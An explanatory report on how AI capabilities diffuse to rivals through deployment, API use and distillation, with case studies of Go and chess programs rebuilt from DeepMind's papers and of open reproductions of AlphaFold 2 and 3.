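# How AI Capabilities Leak Through Deployment, Distillation and Fast Following

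## What rivals can learn from an AI system in use

When one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) builds a system with a new ability, other developers usually match it later. The *lag* is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Some followers get there through their own research. Others learn from the leader, because a developer who wants to profit from an AI system usually has to use it, sell it or publish the work behind it, and each of these gives outsiders something to copy. *Fast following* means matching a rival's result soon after the rival has shown it, through any mix of copying and independent work. This section examines how much an AI system in use reveals to rivals, and how soon.

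For a company, a lead is the time it has to earn back what a model cost, and that time can be too short. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5 earned too little during its four-month lifetime to cover OpenAI's spending on research and development in the four months before its launch. For a state, a lead is the time during which its armed forces and agencies have tools that an adversary lacks. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would be an enormous advantage. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacks that position as an article of faith.

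### How a language model is made and what a customer sees

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. The model is made up of *weights*, numbers learned in training, and everything it can do depends on them. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

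Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large and broad body of text. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) explains that developers pretrain a model intending to train it further. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to reproduce example answers. The next stage, *reinforcement learning*, is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In practice, developers repeat these later stages many times, and Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on the subject, notes that text from other models is now used in most of this process.

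Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and examine these *open-weight* models. Customers can use a *closed* model only through its developer's service, often through an *API*, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. A request and its response make up an *exchange*, the unit in which companies count copying campaigns. The customer sees the response, how long it took and what it cost, but not the weights, the training data or the training method. In most cases, the developer also withholds the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that many recent models write before their answer.

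### Four kinds of knowledge

At minimum, rivals learn from a system in use that its capabilities are possible. This *existence proof* is valuable even when the method is secret, because a research manager who knows that an approach works can commit people and computers to it that would otherwise go to safer projects. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved after the first had shown it was possible.

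GPT-3 provides some evidence. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examined what sped up the development of nine similar models. It found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities was the most important factor, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software for large-scale training. Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model, but in Cottier's judgement they hadn't realised how useful it would be.

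But OpenAI had also published a paper on GPT-3, so the case does not cleanly separate knowing that a result is possible from knowing how to get it. Rivals learn the method from papers, technical reports and released code. Cottier guesses that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (the regular way in which models improve with more data and computing power), another developer would have needed about six months to discover either one, with a wide 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Rivals could therefore arrive at the same idea independently, so a short lag alone does not prove copying. A published method also does not guarantee a quick result. Meta took about two years to replicate GPT-3, which Cottier attributes to the cost of computing power and the scarcity of experienced engineers, since most of the necessary ideas were public by then.

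Anyone with API access can also study how the system behaves, including which tasks it does well, where it fails, how it divides a long job into steps and when it uses tools such as a search engine. These observations help rivals guess how the model was trained, though they don't reveal the full method. For instance, if a coding model runs the tests after every change, its developer probably rewarded it for passing them. Researchers have even worked out some details of closed models' internals by sending carefully chosen requests.

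Finally, a rival can use the outputs themselves as training data, without understanding how the leader built its model. It can collect good responses and train its own model to write similar ones, or it can have the leader's model invent practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses by companies that it accuses of copying, but calls the technique itself legitimate, since AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

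A rival may also steal a model's weights or hire the people who built it, whether or not the model has been deployed.

### Distillation step by step

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to one small enough to serve many users. They observed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that classifies images may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. An ordinary training label records only the right answer, so it lacks this information about the wrong ones.

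Their procedure begins by feeding an input to the teacher, which computes a score *z* (a logit) for each possible answer. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough to matter in training. The student then processes the same input at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities *p*. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the two,

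$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After many inputs, training ends and the student's temperature goes back to 1. Where Hinton and colleagues knew the correct answers, they got better results by training the student on those as well, with a lower weight.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested whether a small network learns better when it is also trained to match a large network's probabilities. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the small network made 146 errors on the test images after ordinary training and 74 with the large network's probabilities added. The large network made 67. In another run, the small network's training images included no 3s. After a correction for its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its only information about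 them was the probability of "3" that the large network had assigned to images of other digits.

In a language model the possible answers are the tokens of the vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the same loss to machine translation at every position in a sentence. They also tried something cruder. They had the teacher translate each sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on these translations in the ordinary way, as though a person had written them. The loss at each position shrinks to

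$$L = -\log p(\text{the token that the teacher wrote})$$

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, calls matching the teacher model's probabilities soft distillation and training on its text hard distillation. As Lambert shows, hard distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and this is what most people now mean when they accuse one company of distilling another's model.

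Rivals can rarely use soft distillation because it needs the teacher's full probabilities, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs do not expose them. Soft distillation in its usual form also requires the student and teacher to split text into the same tokens, which is easiest to arrange within one company's family of models.

An invented example shows what the text leaves out. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and only three words can follow.

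| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Target if the teacher writes "cup" | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| mug | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Student A assigns the same probabilities as the teacher, while student B gives "shoe" a higher probability than "mug". If the teacher outputs "cup" and both students train on that word alone, they have the same loss, −log 0.90, or about 0.11, and the example doesn't show that "mug" is a better answer than "shoe". If they train on the teacher's probabilities instead (at a temperature of 1), student A's loss is 0.36 and student B's is 0.53, so this single example starts to correct student B.

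A rival could recover the missing probabilities by repeating the same request. A hundred requests with the same opening would return "cup" about ninety times, "mug" about nine times and "shoe" about once. Averaged over enough samples, training on these words has the same target as training on the probabilities themselves. But those hundred requests cover only one position, and a long answer has thousands of positions, each preceded by different text.

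In practice, the loss matters less than the example suggests. In Kim and Rush's German–English tests, a single translation accounted on average for 1.3% of the probability the teacher assigned to all possible translations. Yet students trained on the teacher's translations did better from English to German than students trained to match its probabilities word by word, and about equally well from Thai to English. These were small translation models, very different from a modern assistant, but the results show that text alone can transfer much of what a teacher has learned.

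Today, rivals are more often limited by the part of the work that never reaches the customer. If the API withholds the reasoning trace, the student model gets an answer without the steps that led to it. Reinforcement learning is another obstacle, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's text cannot replace them. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the computing power for this stage. Lambert therefore argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation contributes most early in the process, when it gives the student a first grasp of a new domain or way of reasoning. A long stretch of data filtering and reinforcement learning still follows.

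### The parts of a lag

A follower has to notice a result and decide it is worth pursuing, find a method that works, train a model, and release it. The time each step takes can vary widely. Google and DeepMind were slow to see that a model like GPT-3 was useful. By contrast, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude, redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

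A follower has to run experiments to find the method, and Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI assumes that the training run itself takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. The follower then decides when to release its work. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but Cottier estimates that it published its own paper nine months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

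The months in the following timeline are invented. Developer A reaches a new ability in month 0. In the first row, Developer B has only rumours, and each later row adds one source of knowledge to those in the rows above.

| What B can draw on | Noticing | Finding the method | Training | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| + a public demonstration in month 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
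| + use of A's system through an API | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| + A's outputs as training data | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| + a detailed paper | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The demonstration shortens only the time B takes to notice the capability. API access shortens the search for a method, because B can check its guesses against a working system. A's outputs save B from writing or commissioning its own examples, and they may also shorten training. Epoch AI finds weak evidence that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. The paper removes most of the remaining search for a method. None of these sources eliminates the training run or directly shortens the release stage, although competition may shorten it. Anthropic's *2028* argues that developers in a close race will feel pressure to release models sooner and to skip safety measures.

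The choice of month 0 also affects the result. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability reached at a given time, and it is further ahead if unreleased models count. Developers often have a model for some time before the public hears of it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1, its first reasoning model, some time before announcing it. If developer A had likewise waited four months before its demonstration, and B had matched it 13 months after the demonstration, B's lag would be 17 months when counted from the day A first had the ability.

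## Go and chess programs rebuilt from published papers

In October 2017, DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In December, a second paper described AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind didn't release either program's code or weights, so rivals had little to work from except the papers and the knowledge that the method worked. Less than seven months after the first paper, Facebook released a free program that beat top professionals at Go.

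### How the programs learn

Each program combines a neural network with a search procedure. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network takes a board position and computes two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a value *v*, which estimates how the game will end. The search then looks ahead by trying out lines of play. At each step it follows the move *c* with the highest score. In KataGo, a later program of the same type, the score is

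$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total tries}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, *P(c)* is the network's probability for it, and *N(c)* is how often the search has tried it. Suppose that after 100 tries, move A has a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 91 tries, while move B has a value of 0.48, a probability of 0.2 and 9 tries. A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.70, so the search tries B next, since its value is almost as high and it has been tried far less often.

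After several hundred tries, the share that each move has received gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program picks its move from π and plays on until the game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum \pi \log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's estimate of the result. The second is the same cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues used for distillation, with the search as the teacher and the network as the student. A better network makes the next search better, so the program can start from random moves and improve without any human games.

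AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. After four hours it had passed Stockfish, a free chess program that had won the leading computer tournament in 2016. In a 100-game match, the finished AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

### Copies in Go

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, about a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper was published. The code followed the paper closely but came without a trained network. Pascutto estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 1,700 years to train one, so he asked volunteers to run self-play games on their own machines and send in the results.

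Facebook, which could use its own data centres, began work on a Go program in early 2018. On 2 May, Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and took 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had unlimited time. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest public program, by 198 games to 2.

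The team had changed the code midway through training, so nobody could repeat that first run. It then trained a second network from scratch, which Facebook (2019) released the following February. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took 2,000 GPUs and 16 days, and that the network reached superhuman play after nine days. The team calls the result "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, but it couldn't test this in a match. The lag of under seven months therefore runs from DeepMind's publication to Facebook's wins over professionals. DeepMind had also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, which Facebook did not try to copy.

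The Chinese company Tencent built PhoenixGo on the AlphaGo Zero design and released a trained network with it, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Tian and colleagues judged PhoenixGo about as strong as Leela Zero. They also list Tencent's Fine Art among the proprietary programs of this type. Because Tencent kept Fine Art closed, it is hard to say what it cost or how much Tencent relied on DeepMind's papers to build it.

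Leela Zero soon began training partly on games from Facebook's networks, which were stronger at the time. Its last networks were much stronger than Facebook's when both searched the same number of positions. That comparison favoured Leela Zero, because its final network had twice as many layers and so needed more computation for each position.

### How KataGo cut the cost

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, wanted to reach the same level without a large data centre. Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (last revised in 2020), describes KataGo, a program that overtook Facebook's after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years of computing, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so used in Facebook's run. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, though a TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of work. KataGo used at most a tenth as much computing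 as Leela Zero.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each with one change removed. The last column shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without that change.

| Change | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will hold each point of the board, and the final margin | 1.65 |
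| Global pooling | Information from the whole board informs the network's judgement of each area | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs | The network receives some facts ready-made, such as which stones a forced sequence will capture | 1.55 |
| Varied search length | The program searches deeply on some turns and quickly on the others | 1.37 |
| Opponent's reply | The network also predicts the other player's next move | 1.30 |
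| Forced tries, then pruning | The search has to test unlikely moves, but training ignores the tries that were wasted | 1.25 |

The ownership target helps because a Go game otherwise yields only one piece of information, a win or a loss, after hundreds of moves. If the network misjudged one corner, a map of who finally held each point shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't show. Varying the search length helps because the network's two outputs need different kinds of search. The value estimate improves with more finished games, which favours quick searches, while the move probabilities improve only when the search is deep enough to correct the network's first guess. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and trained only on those positions.

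The factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short tests understate the gains, since several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the tests ended, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. Removing the Go-specific inputs reduced training speed by a little over a third, so most of the improvement did not depend on giving the program knowledge of Go. But the methods may not carry over to other games unchanged. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest model, but cautions that the best way to divide computing power in Go may not be the best in chess.

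With KataGo, reaching the 2018 level took little computing, but staying ahead still took a great deal. By 2022 it was the strongest public Go program, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the 19-day run.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

In chess, the followers had to compete with conventional programs, the best of which were already far stronger than any human and still improving. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the adaptation of Leela Zero's code to chess. The project announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, about a month after the AlphaZero paper. That April it came last in the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where its only win in 28 games came after its opponent crashed. In February 2019 it lost the 100-game final to Stockfish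 by one point, and in May 2019 it won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5.

By then, 17 months had passed since the AlphaZero paper. However, AlphaZero had beaten the Stockfish of 2016, and Leela had to beat that of 2019. Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points, where a lead of *d* points means an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so that a lead of 100 points is worth 64%. In its notes on version 14, the Stockfish team estimated that the program had gained about 80 points a year since 2016. Leela therefore probably reached the level that AlphaZero had demonstrated some time before it won the title.

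Leela soon had imitators. One of them, AllieStein, reused Leela's training code but had a new search procedure and a network trained on games between other engines. In 2019 it finished half a point ahead of Leela and reached the final in Leela's place.

Stockfish learned from neural networks in two steps. A network as large as Leela's is too slow for Stockfish, which relies on searching a very large number of positions. In its match with AlphaZero, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. In August 2020, Stockfish adopted NNUE, a type of small network that shogi programmers had invented. It runs fast on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs, so most of the previous calculation can be reused. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 test games against the old formula,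 which experts had written by hand. Version 12, which had further tuning but still used none of Leela's data, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

The second step was distillation. On 14 June 2021, Stockfish switched to a network trained on positions from Leela's self-play games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Leela's large, slow network acts as the teacher and Stockfish's small, fast one as the student, much as in Hinton and colleagues' original work. Leela's evaluations are also more informative than game results. The result of a drawn game labels every position in it as a draw, while Leela might rate one position as nearly won and the next, after a mistake, as level. Unlike in the disputed cases of distillation between AI companies, Stockfish had permission to use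 the data, which the Leela project publishes under an open licence.

It is hard to say how much strength Leela's data added to Stockfish. Version 14, which combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish, won four times as many pairs of games against version 13 as it lost. Its developers called the freedom to combine the two collections essential, but version 14 also had a larger and better-designed network. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written formula was about 90 Elo points weaker than the network when the network arrived, and about 250 points weaker when the developers deleted the formula in 2023. Leela's data and three years of work on the network probably both contributed to that growth.

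Stockfish has continued to depend on Leela. Developers trained the networks for Stockfish 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team used a strong Leela network to rescore all of its hundreds of billions of training positions. That version gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, though it again included other changes.

The TCEC finals between the two programs show how their ranking changed. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of the finals that Stockfish won, and the table also includes the two it lost.

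| How Stockfish evaluated positions | Its score out of 100 in finals against Leela | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula, 2019 to July 2020 | 50.5, 46.5, 47.5, 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Small network without Leela's data, to February 2021 | 54.5, 53 | 53.8 |
| Small network with Leela's data, 2021 to 2025 | 56, 58.5, 52, 52, 57, 58.5, 57.5 | 55.9 |

Stockfish had already regained the title in July 2020, before it used any neural network, so distillation can't explain that win. Distillation may have helped Stockfish stay ahead, though Leela was improving too, and the hardware and openings changed between seasons. Stockfish has won every final since, 12 in a row. In 2026 Leela missed the final, and Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Leela's developers had given their strongest rival a better evaluation function, and Stockfish still had its much faster search.

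### What helped the copiers and what held them back

DeepMind's papers described the network, the training loss and the search well enough for outsiders to rebuild them, but left out some details. Tian and colleagues could not find the constant that balances the search between promising and neglected moves, so they chose their own. The AlphaZero paper did not give the number of recent games to train on, so they used the number from the AlphaGo Zero paper. In December 2018, DeepMind published a fuller paper on AlphaZero. The Leela team soon adopted the newly disclosed details, which made its program stronger and its training more efficient.

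A program that knows the rules of Go or chess can generate as many training games as its computers can play, so nobody had to collect or license data. Facebook's second network learned from about 20 million such games. By contrast, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, have to learn from structures that laboratories have measured.

Games also provide a clear score. Stockfish's developers can detect an improvement of a few Elo points by running tens of thousands of test games, and outsiders can check a rival's results. Facebook first announced a 200–0 record against Leela Zero. A day later, after discovering that a faulty setting had given Leela Zero less time to compute its moves, it replayed the match and corrected the score to 198–2.

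Computing power was the main obstacle, and volunteers overcame it only slowly. By June 2025 their machines had played more than 2.5 billion games for Leela Chess Zero, a number few research groups could pay for. Facebook could complete a training run in 16 days, but the run for the Go program Leela Zero lasted for years, and bugs slowed its first 10–15%.

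## AlphaFold and the models that reproduced it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. The measured structures AlphaFold 2 learned from were public, and academics came close to its accuracy in under seven months, before DeepMind had published the full method. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 on stricter terms, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs has kept a stronger system private.

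### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program first searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact often requires a balancing change on the other. A neural network processes these sequences together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids, and uses each to refine the other. It also makes the entries consistent with one another, since if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Another part of the network turns the table into coordinates for the atoms, and the program then feeds the result back in and repeats the process to improve it.

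DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that then held about 170,000 measured structures. DeepMind also used a form of distillation. It had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on the measured structures and the more confident predictions.

### From a contest result to a public copy

DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2 could do at CASP, a contest held every two years. Teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is

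$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where each *P* is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. The organisers consider about 90 comparable to an experiment. On 30 November 2020 they announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

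The next day John Jumper, who led the project, outlined the design in a short conference talk. Rivals now knew that the goal was achievable and roughly which ideas had worked, but they had no code and few details.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington built its own network, RoseTTAFold, around some of these ideas. The group posted a paper on 15 June 2021, six and a half months after the contest result. RoseTTAFold was more accurate than the other groups' contest entries but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Researchers at Meta later tested both on newly measured proteins, and on a scale from 0 to 1, RoseTTAFold averaged 0.82 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88. Epoch AI treats the case as evidence that a small team can largely reconstruct a breakthrough from limited public information.

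DeepMind published its full paper and code on 15 July 2021, the same day that Baker's paper appeared in a journal. DeepMind had submitted its paper in May, so RoseTTAFold did not prompt the paper. The release let others run AlphaFold 2 but did not include the code for training it. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and its partners wrote their own training code and trained a network, OpenFold, from scratch. They released it in June 2022, about 11 months after DeepMind's paper and 19 months after the contest, and it matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

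### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute over its code

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the design that AlphaFold 3 and its successors share. A large network builds a table of pairs, as in AlphaFold 2. A smaller diffusion network then starts from random atom positions and moves them step by step into a plausible structure.

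*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper with a detailed outline of the algorithms but without code. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and offered a short list of molecules to combine with a protein. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that reviewers and readers couldn't check the results and that *Nature* had ignored its own rules on sharing code. *Nature* replied that private companies fund much research and that it allows exceptions to its rules. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could request the weights, but only for non-commercial use.

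The website's terms prohibited commercial use and training similar structure-prediction models on its outputs, much as AI companies forbid rivals to distil their language models. There is little sign that the ban on training slowed anyone. The followers could learn the method from the paper and train on the PDB, so they did not need AlphaFold 3's predictions. The daily limit would also have made copying slow, because one account could collect only about 3,650 predictions a year.

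AlphaFold 3's ban on commercial use encouraged copying. Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted an equivalent that companies could use too. In June 2026, R&D World noted that the AlphaFold 3 website was still off-limits to commercial users.

### The reproductions of AlphaFold 3

At least four groups released their own versions within a year and a half. Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models* gives the release dates for the Boltz models, and *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) gives the date for OpenFold3. The MIT and Apache licences both allow commercial use.

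| Model | Developer | Date | Months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US company | September 2024 | 4 | Weights and code for running it, but not for training it |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | Weights, training code and data, MIT licence |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | January 2025 | 8 | Weights and training code, Apache licence |
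| Boltz-2 | MIT and partners | June 2025 | 13 | Weights and training code, MIT licence |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 17 | Weights and code, Apache licence |

Chai-1 appeared two months before DeepMind released its code and Boltz-1 six days after, so neither team can have relied much on that code.

How soon the followers caught up depended on the task. One common test is to predict where a *ligand*, a smaller molecule such as a drug, sits on a protein. On PoseBusters, a set of such cases, IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* puts Chai-1 at about 77% and AlphaFold 3 at about 76%, based partly on Chai Discovery's own materials. In MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1*, the developers announced that Boltz-1 had reached the same level. But they had compared it with Chai-1, and MIT Jameel Clinic inferred from that result that it also matched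 AlphaFold 3.

Matching AlphaFold 3 on antibodies took much longer. Antibodies attach to a target, the antigen, through flexible loops that are hard to predict. Hua, Ma and colleagues, who released the open model OpenDDE in July 2026, collected 164 recent antibody structures for *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). They counted how often each model got the contact between antibody and target at least roughly right. Chai-1 scored 16.7%, OpenFold3 21.9%, Boltz-1 25.0% and Protenix-v1, a 2026 version of ByteDance's model, 50.0%. When Jang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 and Protenix-v1 on the same collection, they scored 47.7% and 45.9% respectively. The early copies were therefore far behind on antibodies, and ByteDance needed more than a year and a half to roughly match AlphaFold 3.

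AlphaFold 3 also did well on unfamiliar ligands. The Runs N' Poses benchmark, described in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), contains 2,600 proteins with bound ligands and measures how closely each case resembles the models' training data. On the least familiar cases, Jang and colleagues found success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2 (an open model from the research institute Biohub), 21.1% for Protenix-v1 and 15.6% for OpenDDE. More than two years after its publication, AlphaFold 3 was still ahead of all three, though only slightly ahead of ESMFold2. When OpenFold3 came out, Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* found it roughly equal to AlphaFold 3 on ligands that resembled its training data but behind on the most unfamiliar ones.

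### Isomorphic's private system

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which it uses to develop medicines with partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis. The company published examples and test scores but did not release code, weights or a public service. The technical report, Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), gives little information about the method. *STORM* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, notes that the report gives a cut-off date for the training data without specifying what the data was.

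Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports that IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, against 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. It made highly accurate predictions for 39% of 334 antibody structures unlike those in its training data, against 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for Boltz-2. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a drug binds. Earlier systems did this less accurately than slow physics simulations. On one standard set, IsoDDE's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, against 0.78 for the simulations. On another, the two were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72.

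Outside scientists were impressed but could not check the results. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". He thought its success with unfamiliar molecules meant that Isomorphic had found something new. James Fraser, of the University of California, San Francisco, expected that rivals would need some time, and probably some hints about Isomorphic's method, to catch up. In an Endpoints News article carried by Patsnap Synapse, the computational chemist Pat Walters warned that information about test cases can easily slip into the training data of models that predict binding, and that Isomorphic had not explained how it separated the two. Ramy Farid, whose company Schrödinger sells the physics simulations that IsoDDE was compared with, also said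 the report lacked the detail needed to judge that comparison.

Isomorphic kept the system private, so followers have little more than a list of tests to aim for and, if they trust the reported scores, proof that such a system can be built.

### Whether anyone has caught up

OpenDDE has the strongest claim to have matched IsoDDE. Hua and colleagues say it reaches IsoDDE's level of accuracy, and they released its code and weights under an Apache licence. But their comparison of model size and accuracy on antibodies still shows OpenDDE behind IsoDDE. They also say they focused on proteins binding to other proteins, and they do not claim that OpenDDE is optimised for drug molecules.

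The next table sets Isomorphic's figures, as reported by Clinical Laboratory International, beside results from tests by Jang and colleagues. FoldBench is a public benchmark with separate sections for antibodies and ligands. The last column gives the best result among Protenix-v1, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Test | AlphaFold 3 (Isomorphic) | IsoDDE (Isomorphic) | AlphaFold 3 (Jang and colleagues) | Best open model (Jang and colleagues) |
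|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench, antibodies | 47.9 | 75.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 (OpenDDE) |
| FoldBench, ligands | 64.9 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 (ESMFold2) |
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar ligands | 23.3 | 50 | 28.9 | 27.8 (ESMFold2) |

AlphaFold 3's scores differ by up to six points between the two sources, so small gaps mean little. For ligands, the gap between IsoDDE and the open models is more than six points. Jang and colleagues combined the internal tables of AlphaFold 3 and the three open models, which raised the best FoldBench ligand score to 67.7%. On the least familiar ligands, the best combination only equalled AlphaFold 3.

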